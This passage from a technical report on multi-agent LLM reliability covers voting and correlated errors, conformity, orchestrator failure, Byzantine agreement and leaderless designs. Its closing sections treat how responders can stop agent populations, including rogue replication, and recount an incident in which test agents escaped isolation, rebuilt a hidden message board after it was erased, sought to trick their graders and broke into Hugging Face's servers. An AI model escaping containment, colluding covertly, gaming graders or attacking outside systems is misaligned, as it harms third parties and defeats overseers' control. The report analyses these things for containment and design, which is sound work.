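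With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The most accurate judges had even more closely related errors. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored the shared errors.

### When every copy agrees

Redundancy also requires a way to detect faults. Comparing two copies can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. That can be enough if the system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems: the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls, which ran two different programs and disconnected if the outputs differed too much, and a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when the outputs of its two programs didn't match. Similarly, if two agents reach different conclusions, the research service could hold back the report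 and ask a person.

If the copies agree on a wrong answer, comparing their answers does not reveal the error. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers were all the same. On three standard sets of questions, the candidates were unanimous more than half the time, and 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

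Checking answers against new evidence caught some of these errors but missed most. When the model was shown documents with evidence against its answer, it dropped 14% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers on the three standard sets, but only 3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling it to play devil's advocate without new evidence changed none of the 746 answers.

### Agents that follow their peers

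Agents that discuss a question before voting can lose whatever independence they had. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of seven agents discussing whether spiders approach people. At first, four agents had the right answer and three the wrong one, all with modest confidence, so a majority vote at that point would have been correct. After three rounds of discussion, the group had settled on the wrong answer, and one agent that had started with the right answer reported 80% confidence in the wrong one.

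Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured this effect in 23 models. Each model answered alone, then again after reading that its peers had chosen a particular wrong answer. The peers were scripted, so every model faced the same pressure. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that a model changed to the peers' wrong answer.

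| What the model read | General knowledge | Hard science | Short factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15% | 46% | 55% |
| Four wrong peers, unanimous | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. But even among correct answers that had survived one wrong peer, Hussain and Nielbo found that four wrong peers overturned 15% on general knowledge and 34% on hard science. Models were most likely to switch on facts they couldn't work out for themselves. This is a problem for a research service, because much of its work is looking up such facts.

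The evidence on model size is mixed. Hussain and Nielbo found that a model's accuracy, but not its size, predicted how often it switched answers on the multiple-choice questions. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at most 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) adopted the wrong answer 28% of the time when no peer supported the right one, compared with 7% for models with at least 27 billion. The smallest model in Hussain and Nielbo's study had 14 billion parameters, which may partly explain why the findings differ. The comparison in *LLMs Trust Their Own* also includes only two small models.

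Making agents more stubborn has a drawback, because agents that ignore wrong peers also tend to ignore right ones. The best published remedy that Hussain and Nielbo tested was prompting a model to reflect on its answer. On general knowledge, models prompted this way kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers when peers were wrong, but corrected 15.3 points fewer of their wrong answers when peers were right. Prompting the model to reason step by step before answering improved both figures, but only in subjects where it could derive the answer.

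*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that wrong peers mislead a model more effectively than right peers correct it. It recommends that agents check each other's answers against the evidence instead of counting them as votes. An operator who still wants a vote can use blind voting, one of the controls Reid and colleagues suggest, in which agents answer before seeing each other's answers. This stops agents from copying each other but doesn't prevent mistakes they all learned in training.

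### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the boldest claims for voting. It reports 3.4 errors per million steps, compared with about 50,000 (5%) for a single agent. That would meet the Six Sigma manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million. The system divides a job into small steps, has five agents attempt each step, and takes the answer with the most votes. If the vote is close, it adds more agents, up to thirteen. The agents use cheap models from three companies.

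They assume that errors are independent, on the grounds that each run starts from a different random seed. But a new seed only changes which words a model happens to pick, and leaves whatever it learned in training as it was. Patel and colleagues themselves report an error correlation of about 0.4 between runs of one model and 0.08 between models from different families. They also give a formula for correlated errors, which has much the same form as the beta-factor model. If p is one agent's error rate, P the error rate of an independent vote and ρ the correlation, the group's error rate is

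$$(1-\rho)\,P + \rho\,p$$

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. That is about a twelfth of a single agent's error rate, but more than a thousand times the headline figure.

Patel and colleagues make an algebraic mistake when they conclude from this formula that the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. At 0.99, the formula gives an error rate of nearly 5%, which is no better than one agent's. Thirteen agents would meet the standard only with a correlation below about 0.00005.

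The 3.4 doesn't look like a measurement either. The error rates in an appendix come from the same sum as in the five-agent vote, which gives about 1 per million for thirteen agents. The rule for adding agents is also a problem. By default, the system accepts an answer with at least 60% of the votes, so if four of the first five agents were wrong, it would accept their answer without any extra votes. Even with independent errors, at least four of the first five agents would be wrong about 30 times per million.

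Confirming such a low error rate by testing would take nearly 900,000 steps without a single error. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error all the agents share. Their system may well be useful, but a customer should expect an improvement closer to twelvefold than to the claimed 14,700-fold.

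### Spares that share a part

An outage in one cloud region can stop models from two competing companies if both rent machines there, so the models are not fully independent backups. If each provider is down 0.5% of the time, and the region causes 0.2 percentage points of that, then β, the fraction of downtime with a common cause, is 0.4. Both providers are then down together for almost 18 hours a year, compared with 13 minutes if their failures were independent.

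The research service's two search tools could have the same weakness. If both need one shared credential C, the search term in the service's formula changes from max(S₁, S₂) to

$$C \cdot \max(S_1, S_2)$$

If each search tool is up 99% of the time, both are down at once for less than an hour a year. If the system that checks their shared credential is up 99.9% of the time, search is unavailable for nearly ten hours a year. The second tool still protects the service against a fault in the first, but the credential is a single point of failure.

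Shared origins are harder to spot in models. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two versions of Meta's Llama model both erred, they picked the same wrong answer 97% of the time. This is unsurprising, because one was based on the other's family. But a Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both erred, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An operator who chose these two for diversity would have had almost no protection when both were wrong.

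An engineer can find hidden links by listing what each spare needs, such as machines, network addresses, keys, billing accounts and safety filters, and looking for entries that appear on more than one list. The lists should include the wording of the task, because an ambiguous question from a customer could mislead every worker in the same way. Ron and colleagues traced some of the agents' failures to an ambiguous passage in the specification. To find errors that the models share, the engineer has to test them on questions with known answers and count how often they fail on the same question.

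### What diversity costs

Using different models reduces shared errors. Patel and colleagues' formula, applied to their two correlations, gives a five-agent vote an error rate of about 2.1% if all five agents use one model and about 0.5% if they use different families. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise treats agreement between independently trained models as a check on answers, and identifies uncorrelated errors as the decisive condition for it to work.

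A vote among five agents takes about five times as many model calls as a single agent, and a group that mixes different models also needs separate instructions for each model.

Diverse models also differ in quality, and weak ones can outvote a strong one. Suppose one agent is wrong 5% of the time and two others 25% of the time, all independently. Their majority is wrong 8% of the time, so the best agent alone would do better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar loss in practice. A majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which from the vote. The paper attributes the loss to correlated errors, since models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Differences in quality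 could also have contributed. If the operator knows from past tests which model is strongest, giving it more weight would help.

Each added provider or tool is also another place to attack. Suppose every provider sees the customers' questions and has a 1% chance of a breach each year. With three providers, the chance of at least one breach is about 3%. The service stays available as long as any one provider works, but a leak at any of them exposes the customer. An operator can limit this exposure by sending no questions to the backup providers until the main one fails, but then it can't use them for voting.

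Mixing different models doesn't reliably stop a falsehood that enters through the agents' conversation or shared files. The AI Village group that searched for an invented mailing list included models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Reid and colleagues conclude that such a mix can weaken a cascade without preventing it. A program that checked whether the mailing-list file held any addresses would have helped more than another agent.

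## Orchestrators and leaderless designs

The research service has spare workers and a spare search tool but only one orchestrator. Its operator could protect that orchestrator, have another agent take over if it fails, or redesign the service so that no agent is in charge. The choice affects how the agents divide their work and catch mistakes, as well as what happens after a crash.

### What the service loses with its orchestrator

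Suppose the orchestrator crashes halfway through a long report. It had split the customer's question into thirty searches, and the workers had finished eighteen. Each worker has only its own search, so the overall plan is lost with the orchestrator, along with the record of progress. The notes store holds eighteen sets of notes, but it doesn't show that the orchestrator had found three of them too thin and was going to repeat those searches.

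The operator can prevent both losses by having the orchestrator save its plan and the status of every search to a file after each step. A replacement can then read the file and continue. Without it, the replacement has to plan again and may split the question differently, in which case the old notes no longer match the new searches.

The orchestrator also checks results and has the authority to stop or reassign workers. A file can't do either job, so another agent or program has to take over, and it needs credentials that let it act. For example, if only the orchestrator may delete notes, a worker that replaces it can't remove a false one.

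### Sub-agents left running

Workers don't necessarily stop when their orchestrator does. Each is usually a separate program, often on a different machine, and runs until it finishes, reaches a limit or receives an instruction to stop. A crashed orchestrator can't send that instruction, and the workers it leaves running are called orphaned sub-agents.

Orphans cost money and can obstruct recovery. In the research service, each agent makes four model calls a minute, and the account allows 60. If a new orchestrator starts twelve new workers while the old twelve are still running, the 25 agents make 100 calls a minute, and the provider refuses calls from both old and new workers. The old workers also keep adding notes for a plan that is no longer in use. If each old worker had launched two helpers, another 24 agents would be running, and the first orchestrator may have had no record of them.

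One remedy is a lease, a permission to work that expires unless someone renews it. If the orchestrator regularly renews each worker's lease for another ten minutes, all the workers stop within ten minutes of its crash. The harness has to enforce the limit, because a model might not follow an instruction to stop. A helper's lease should also end no later than the lease of the worker that launched it. But if a replacement orchestrator takes fifteen minutes to start, all the workers will already have stopped, leaving twelve searches unfinished. The operator can reduce such losses by choosing longer leases and keeping a list of every running agent outside the orchestrator, so that a replacement can take over the agents that are still running instead of duplicating them.

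### How often the orchestrator is to blame

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced failed runs to the agents that caused them. They built four systems, for in-depth research, coding, web browsing and answering questions from retrieved documents. Each had GPT-4o as the orchestrator and two to four specialised workers. Annotators blamed the orchestrator for errors in planning or in choosing a worker, and blamed the workers for errors in using tools. On average, the orchestrator caused 67.7% of failures and the workers caused the rest. The orchestrator's share ranged from about 64% in web browsing to 79% in document retrieval.

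These figures are shares of blame, not failure rates, and an orchestrator has more chances to fail than any one worker. In a run of ten steps, it makes ten decisions, while three workers share ten actions. If every decision and action were equally likely to cause a failure, the orchestrator would cause half of the failures and each worker a sixth. Compared with that half, a 67.7% share means that the orchestrator erred about twice as often per step as the workers did. Even this may overstate the orchestrator's error rate, because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, an orchestrator often works around a worker's mistake, which strains its own reasoning and adds to its apparent share of the failures.

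An experiment by Kim and colleagues also suggests that strengthening the workers can help more than strengthening the orchestrator. They combined strong and weak models from the same company on a web research benchmark. For all three companies tested, groups with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than groups with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. This is consistent with the blame figures, because weak workers give the orchestrator more mistakes to deal with.

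Zhu and colleagues then tested many models from 2025 or earlier as orchestrators of seven workers on 679 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 44% of tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got the most individual steps right, 61%, but completed only 29% of tasks. Models that reason at length before acting did badly, with GPT-5 completing 12% of tasks and DeepSeek-R1 7%. Reducing GPT-5's reasoning from high to low raised its step accuracy from 25% to 30% and cut its token use by about 69%. The researchers suggest that a model's own long reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports. That is plausible, but they tested it directly on only two models.

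The paper's main theoretical claim concerns the orchestrator's uncertainty about which worker to call next. If it would choose worker i with probability p_i, its uncertainty in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

This is zero when the choice is certain and about 2.8 when all seven workers are equally likely. Zhu and colleagues describe its course over time t with the curve

$$\bar H(t) = A e^{-\gamma t}\sin(\omega t+\phi) + \beta \ln(t+1) + H_0$$

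The first term oscillates and dies away as the orchestrator works out the task, and the logarithm rises slowly as the orchestrator's record of the conversation grows. The curve fits the data closely, but it has six adjustable numbers and the main fits cover only six steps. It could fit almost any smooth pattern about as well, so the close fit is weak evidence for the theory.

### Which faults an orchestrated chain recovers from

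In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) introduced five kinds of fault into a chain of arithmetic steps, where each step used the previous step's result. They ran each fault thirty times with Claude Sonnet 4.6, then repeated the test with the same calculations presented as a loan application passing through four roles.

| Fault | Correct final answers, arithmetic | Correct final answers, loan approval |
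|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The working text contains false information | 0% | 0% |
| Two agents report conflicting results | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed, the model did the sum itself. In the last three cases, nothing indicated a fault, and the error spread to every later step. Retrying didn't help because the fault was still there. Restarting a crashed orchestrator is the same kind of retry, so it fixes the crash but doesn't correct a false claim in the saved plan.

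In one version of the test, researchers gave a model in charge of routing the correct earlier result, and recovery from these hidden faults was 67%. Without that result, recovery fell to 8%, about the same as with no such router. An orchestrator therefore needs a trustworthy reference to check against, such as the original table for the cement factory. Just asking it to look for mistakes may achieve little.

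The experiment used one model playing every role in turn, so it tests how the model reacts to bad inputs, not how a real group of agents behaves. The zeros are also partly due to the design, since each step had to use the previous result. The contrast between visible and hidden faults is more informative, and it also appeared with two other Claude models.

### Fixed leaders and elected ones

A fixed leader, like the orchestrator in the research service, keeps its role even if it stops working. A replaceable leader has the same duties, but the other members can elect a successor. In a leaderless design, the members share those duties or follow rules that make a leader unnecessary.

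In a typical election system, the leader's harness sends the other members a short signal every few seconds. If a member receives no signal for thirty seconds, it becomes a candidate for a new term, numbered one higher than the last. Each member votes for at most one candidate per term, and a candidate with votes from more than half of all members becomes leader. No term can have two leaders, because any two majorities of the group share at least one member, and that member votes only once per term.

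If a network fault splits the thirteen agents into groups of seven and six, only the group of seven can elect a leader. The old leader may be among the six and still sending instructions, so the notes store and other shared services should reject any instruction with an outdated term number.

Elections can save a lot of downtime. In the availability calculation for the research service, the orchestrator is down for 44 hours a year. If it fails once a week, each failure lasts about 50 minutes. If an election takes one minute and the new leader needs four more to read the saved plan, the orchestrator's downtime falls to about four hours a year, and the whole service's downtime falls from 107 hours to about 68.

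The thirty-second limit has to suit the system. The harness should send the signal, because if the model sent it, one slow call could trigger an unnecessary election. But a harness can keep sending signals while its model writes nonsense, and this gray failure would never trigger an election. A new leader may also repeat the old one's mistakes, because it usually runs on the same model and reads the same plan.

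### Byzantine agreement

An election of this kind assumes that a failed leader stops sending messages. A leader with a Byzantine fault might instead tell some workers to publish a report and others to withhold it. Byzantine agreement protocols ensure that, despite such faults, all honest members (those that follow the protocol) reach the same decision. If all the honest members start with the same value, they decide on that value.

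With three members, one liar can prevent agreement. Suppose the orchestrator tells worker 1 to publish and worker 2 to hold. Worker 1 asks worker 2 what it heard, and worker 2 answers "hold". Worker 1 would have received the same two messages if the orchestrator were honest and worker 2 were lying, so it can't tell which of them to believe.

A fourth member solves the problem. If a lying orchestrator tells workers 1 and 2 to publish and worker 3 to hold, the workers can compare what they heard. Each then has two reports of "publish" and one of "hold", so all three publish. If the orchestrator is honest and worker 3 lies, workers 1 and 2 still have two true reports out of three and follow the orchestrator's order.

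In general, a group needs at least

$$n = 3f + 1$$

members to tolerate f faulty ones. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved this in 1980 for messages without signatures. The bound also applies to signed messages if nobody knows how long a message may take, for the following reason. A member can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the f faulty members may never answer. Two members may therefore act on different sets of n − f replies, which have at least n − 2f senders in common. If all the common senders could be liars, they could tell the two members different things. The overlap therefore has to be larger than f, so n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

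| Faulty members tolerated | Members needed | Replies to wait for | Smallest overlap | Honest members in the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | At least 1 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 5 | At least 1 |

The research service's thirteen agents could therefore reach agreement even if four of them lied, but twelve agents could not. Twelve would have to act on eight replies, and two sets of eight may share only four senders, all of them liars.

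Agents can follow the protocol and still agree on a false answer. If all thirteen have read the false note about the cement factory, each honestly reports 40,000 tonnes, and the protocol guarantees that they settle on that figure. The bound also applies to the number of faulty members, regardless of how many separate causes there are. A single corrupted model used by all twelve workers produces twelve faulty members, three times as many as the group can tolerate.

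Agents built on language models can use these protocols to agree on a number or a choice between fixed options. Comparing their essays word for word doesn't work, because even honest agents rarely write identical sentences.

### Success rates with and without an orchestrator

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the four arrangements (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid) in 260 configurations of models and tasks. They gave the single agent and each group the same total token budget, so each agent in a group had fewer tokens than the single agent. The table shows average success rates on five of their six benchmarks.

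| Task | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Step-by-step planning | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

Results differ much more between tasks than between groups with and without an orchestrator. In financial analysis, agents could study regulation, company filings and operations separately. The planning task, crafting objects in Minecraft, often needed only three steps in a fixed order, and the group used its budget on messages. On the sixth benchmark, computer administration, centralised groups scored 27.8%, compared with 34.4% for a single agent.

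Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents. This trace-level measure estimates, from the records of each run, how much extra computing work coordination failures cause. It does not mean that groups fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed 53.4% of the time. The study also uses a task-level measure with a similar name, which divides a group's failure rate by the single agent's.

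| Arrangement | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column is calculated from the success rates. Kim and colleagues put the task-level figure slightly higher, at about 1.1 to 1.3. Either way, independent groups failed perhaps a fifth more often than a single agent, while the other groups did about as well as a single agent.

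The trace-level figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of wasted work. It is by far the highest for the independent agents, even though they never communicated and the researchers found no coordination failures among them. In the statistical model that predicts success, the trace-level measure had no clear effect of its own once the model accounted for other features of coordination. It had a modest effect only in combination with how well a single agent did on the task.

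The breakdown of errors is better evidence that checking helps. Independent agents lost track of earlier information in 24.1% of cases, decentralised ones in 11.2% and centralised ones in 8.3%. The independent group's aggregator only joined the answers together, so nothing in that design could catch a mistake. Review by an orchestrator and debate among equals both reduced these errors, and the orchestrator's review did slightly better. Hybrid groups, which used both, took 44 turns per task, compared with 26 to 28 for groups that used only one. Coordination failures occurred in 12.4% of the hybrid groups' cases and 1.8% of the centralised groups' cases.

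### Slow workers and conflicting edits

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed assignments and free choice of tasks cause different problems. Each team had up to five agents and had to complete twenty small programming tasks. The researchers assigned the tasks in advance in some teams, while in others the agents chose tasks themselves and discussed them as they worked.

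The possible gain from a team depends on how much of the work its members can do at the same time. If a fraction p can run in parallel on s agents, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With five agents, the theoretical speedup is about 3.6 times when 90% of the work can run in parallel, but only 1.2 times when 20% can. The real teams usually gained less.

| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents chose tasks |
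|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Seconds by which the slowest agent exceeded the average, per round | 2.64 | 1.42 |

The agents that chose their own tasks sometimes edited the same file at once, overwrote each other's finished work or started a task before the code it needed existed. But they waited less for slow agents, because a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one hadn't started. In these experiments, the conflicts delayed teams more than slow agents did, and the typical self-organised team was slower than one agent working alone.

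Mieczkowski and colleagues call the teams with assigned tasks centralised, but no orchestrator was running in them. The comparison therefore shows the value of a clear division of labour, but not the value of a supervising leader or the effect of that leader failing. Agents can also divide labour without a leader, as they did through the shared repository in Carlini's compiler project.

### DecentLLMs

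Some leaderless designs aim to withstand members that lie. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents one called DecentLLMs as an alternative to systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. In those systems, a bad leader can waste a round of voting. A mediocre answer can also win, because any agent with a worse answer of its own will vote for it.

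In DecentLLMs, a group of workers answers the question, each without seeing the others' answers. A separate group of evaluators then scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. The evaluators exchange their scores, and each one combines them with the same formula, so they all pick the same winner. If A_ij is the list of five scores that evaluator j gives to answer i, the combined score is the geometric median, the point z with the smallest total distance to all the lists:

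$$s_i = \arg\min_{z} \sum_j \lVert z - A_{ij} \rVert$$

With one criterion instead of five, the geometric median would be the ordinary median. A single extreme score can't move it far. In one example, eight honest evaluators gave the best answer totals between 66 and 100, and a dishonest one gave it zero. The plain average was 79, but the geometric median was 88.2, almost the same as the honest evaluators' average of 88.8.

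Jo and Park report that choosing the top-scored answer gave 71% accuracy on 100 exam questions, compared with 64% for a two-thirds vote on a leader's answer and 50% for a majority vote. However, they didn't run the voting systems. They assumed that the leader would propose the worst answer that could still win, which with nine workers is the fourth best under a two-thirds vote and the fifth best under a majority vote. The top-scored answer should beat those almost by definition, and a real leader would often propose a better answer than they assumed.

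The speed test also assumes the worst case, in which one dishonest leader follows another. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of the number of dishonest agents, while the leader-based systems took longer with each additional one. But if the order of leaders were random, a group of thirteen agents with four dishonest ones would need only 1.4 leaders on average to reach an honest one. The worst case becomes likely only if an attacker can influence the order.

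Jo and Park tested DecentLLMs with dishonest workers and dishonest evaluators. The dishonest workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers, which evaluators can spot fairly easily. The dishonest evaluators gave full marks to a dishonest worker and zero to everyone else. With eight honest evaluators and six dishonest ones, the system still chose a correct answer. The 3f + 1 rule would allow only four dishonest members out of fourteen, but it doesn't apply here because DecentLLMs uses signatures and assumes that every message arrives within a known time. If an honest agent's model call takes longer than that, the agent looks faulty.

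When seven of the fifteen evaluators were dishonest, the system chose the dishonest worker's answer. An honest majority is therefore not always enough, although the paper claims that the geometric median works reliably with one. The five-part scores may be partly responsible. The ordinary median of the published total scores would have been 66 for the best answer and 39 for the dishonest one.

The same example shows that evaluators can agree and still be wrong. They agreed on a combined score of 83.0 for one wrong answer and only 55.6 for one correct answer.

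The workers ran open models on separate machines, which removes one common dependency. But all the models came from two families, Qwen and Gemma, and the workers all had the same question and the same kind of instructions. Three of the eight honest evaluators were OpenAI models. If an OpenAI outage removed those three while six dishonest evaluators were active, the dishonest evaluators would outnumber the five remaining honest ones.

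### MeshHeal

Gray failures need a different defence because a degraded agent still follows the protocol and answers, but does its work badly. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a leaderless network that detects such agents, works around them and readmits them once they recover.

Each agent has some abilities, such as geometry, and can contact only its neighbours. For every ability, it estimates the number of steps to the nearest agent that has it. The estimate is zero if the agent has the ability, and otherwise one more than the lowest estimate among its neighbours. A task enters the network at a random agent, which works out the abilities the task needs. Each agent along the route does the part it can and forwards the rest towards the nearest agent that can continue, so no agent needs a map of the whole network.

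A neighbour with the same abilities reviews every contribution before anyone uses it. The reviewer scores it three times between 0 and 1, and the median counts. If the median is 0.40 or lower, two reviewers discuss the work and score it again. If their average is also 0.40 or lower, they replace the contribution with a correction. Disagreement among the three initial scores can also trigger the discussion, but the threshold is a standard deviation of 0.55 and the maximum possible is about 0.58, so this happens only when two scores are near one end of the scale and the third is near the other.

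These reviews protect the current task. Over many tasks, they also show whether an agent does consistently worse than its peers. The network first monitors such an agent and sends all its work to two reviewers. If the poor scores continue, the network isolates the agent, which can still relay messages but gets no ordinary tasks. It does get occasional test tasks, because otherwise the network could not detect that it had recovered.

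Chen, Lin and colleagues simulated gray failures by secretly giving some agents a weaker model. While agents were degraded, MeshHeal answered 83.9% of questions correctly and used 51,000 tokens per task. Symphony, the best competing system, was slightly less accurate at 80.7% and used more than twice as many tokens, 115,000 per task. In sparse networks of up to 576 agents, MeshHeal isolated every degraded agent.

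The researchers leave crashes, lies and other faults to later work. Their method also depends on comparing agents with one another. In the tests, healthy agents used a strong model for work within their abilities. If the provider replaced that model with a weaker one, all the agents, including the reviewers, would get worse together. No agent would stand out, so the network would probably isolate none of them. If the provider stopped the service altogether, rerouting couldn't help, because every agent would need it.

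### Does a leaderless system have a single point of failure?

Supporters of leaderless designs often start from the weakness of orchestrators. Chen, Lin and colleagues, for example, describe central coordination as creating "a catastrophic single point of failure". It's tempting to draw a broader conclusion:

1. In a leaderless system, the group can carry on without any one of its agents.
2. Only an agent can be a single point of failure.
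3. So a leaderless system has no single point of failure.

The argument is valid, but premise 2 is false because an API key can be a single point of failure too. Even if the research service's thirteen agents had no leader and shared every duty, they would stop when the provider rejected their key. The model provider, the notes store and a computer that hosts all the agents can also be single points of failure.

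Premise 1 isn't always true either. If only one agent in a MeshHeal network knows geometry, no other agent can replace it when it fails. An agent can also be the only link between two halves of a sparse network. Removing the leader makes agents interchangeable only if several of them can do each job and reach the others.

This step may achieve little on its own. If the service's workers could take over the orchestrator's duties perfectly, the yearly loss of availability would fall from 107 hours to about 64. Nearly all of the remaining hours come from the provider, the key and the notes store, and rearranging the agents would not reduce them.

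Leaderless designs are most useful when faults affect only a few agents or messages. Agents can then take over a slow agent's tasks, route work around a degraded neighbour or get a lost message by another path. This fits the earlier comparison, in which a flat layout completed far more tasks than a hierarchy when messages between agents went wrong. When agents belong to different owners, there may also be no leader they would all accept.

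An orchestrator is more useful when the parts of a job have to fit together, because someone has to notice that two sections of a report give different figures for the same factory, or that nobody has answered half the question. Peers can check each other's contributions, as they do in MeshHeal, but each reviewer there judges one contribution, not the whole report. The orchestrator needs evidence to check the work against, and it shouldn't be the only agent that can restart the work.

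The research service could separate these jobs. The orchestrator could save a list of searches and later check the finished report. Workers could claim searches from the list, with each search assigned to only one worker. If the orchestrator failed for half an hour, the workers could continue with the remaining searches, provided their leases lasted that long. The customer would get the report late, but the orchestrator would no longer be a single point of failure during short outages.

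## Stopping a population of agents on purpose

Leases and a saved list of searches keep the research service running while its orchestrator is down, even if someone shut it down on purpose. Suppose the workers have started breaking into other companies' databases to answer customers' questions. To stop them, a responder needs the same dependency graph that an engineer would use to find and remove single points of failure, because the responder is looking for one to disable.

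### Four conditions

A responder can stop harmful agents by cutting off a shared resource if the responder controls it, the agents need it and can't replace it in time, and the harm to everyone else who relies on it is acceptable.

Agents may be able to keep running without a resource they use to coordinate. If the responder deletes the notes store, the workers lose access to each other's findings, but each can keep breaking into databases alone. None of them can continue without both a model and a machine to run on.

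Replacement is a question of speed. Suppose the agents take an average time R to replace a resource they have lost, and the responder takes an average time D to find the replacement and cut it off too. Over many rounds, the agents have the resource for this share of the time:

$$\frac{D}{D+R}$$

This is the availability formula again, with D as the mean time to failure and R as the mean time to repair, but here the responder wants availability to be low. If agents need an hour to get another account and the provider takes three hours to suspend each one, they can work 75% of the time. If the provider takes fifteen minutes, they can work 20% of the time. Agents with a stock of spare accounts can switch at once, so R is close to zero and they can work almost continuously, however quickly the provider suspends each account.

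The conditions give very different answers depending on where the agents run.

| | Agents in one company's cluster | Agents using stolen model access | Agents running open-weight models on many machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they need | The company's machines and model | A model, but no particular key | Machines, power and a copy of the model |
| Can they replace it in time? | Only if they have access to machines elsewhere | Often, with another stolen key | Yes, if enough copies survive |
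| Does one responder control it? | Yes | Each provider controls only its own model | No |
| Who else does the cut harm? | The company and perhaps its customers | The key's rightful owner | Possibly everyone on the same network or power grid |

Agents in a company's own cluster (a group of connected computers) are the easiest to stop, because the company can end their programs without asking anyone. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance, and contrast it with open environments, where no central authority governs the agents.

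Stolen model access is a middle case, because the provider can suspend a key within seconds but the thieves may have others. The resale service Jet Night presumably had spare keys, since it came back after its outages. A provider can do better by looking for the same behaviour across many accounts and blocking them all. The agents may then move to a competitor's model, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

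Once agents run an open-weight model on many machines, responders cannot ask a model provider to cut them off, and the machines may belong to thousands of people in different countries. The hardest case is rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves to new machines and acquire resources without permission. If responders remove 99.9% of 10,000 copies and the remaining ten double in number every week, the population is back to its old size in ten weeks.

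### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a population of agents in OpenAI's cluster attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents got past the isolation that separated them from the internet and from each other.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* both cover the incident in detail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for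 a way to trick the program they thought would grade them. The board was inside a service that supplied the agents with software packages.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to agents using an earlier message board, but decide not to stop the run |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the package service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and starts a fresh copy, which erases the board |
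| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and starts containing them |
| 23 July | OpenAI has shut down all known work with the research model's family |
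| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Erasing the board did little to stop agents from exchanging messages. The first agents of the new tests started on the evening of 7 July, and some were exchanging messages about 20 hours later. OpenAI disabled the new message areas early on 20 July, more than eleven days after that. Agents could therefore use a board for about 93% of the time between the restart and the containment. According to OpenAI, the agents that built the new board used a model trained while earlier agents were leaving each other notes in the same service. The model may therefore have kept a tendency to leave notes even after the messages were deleted.

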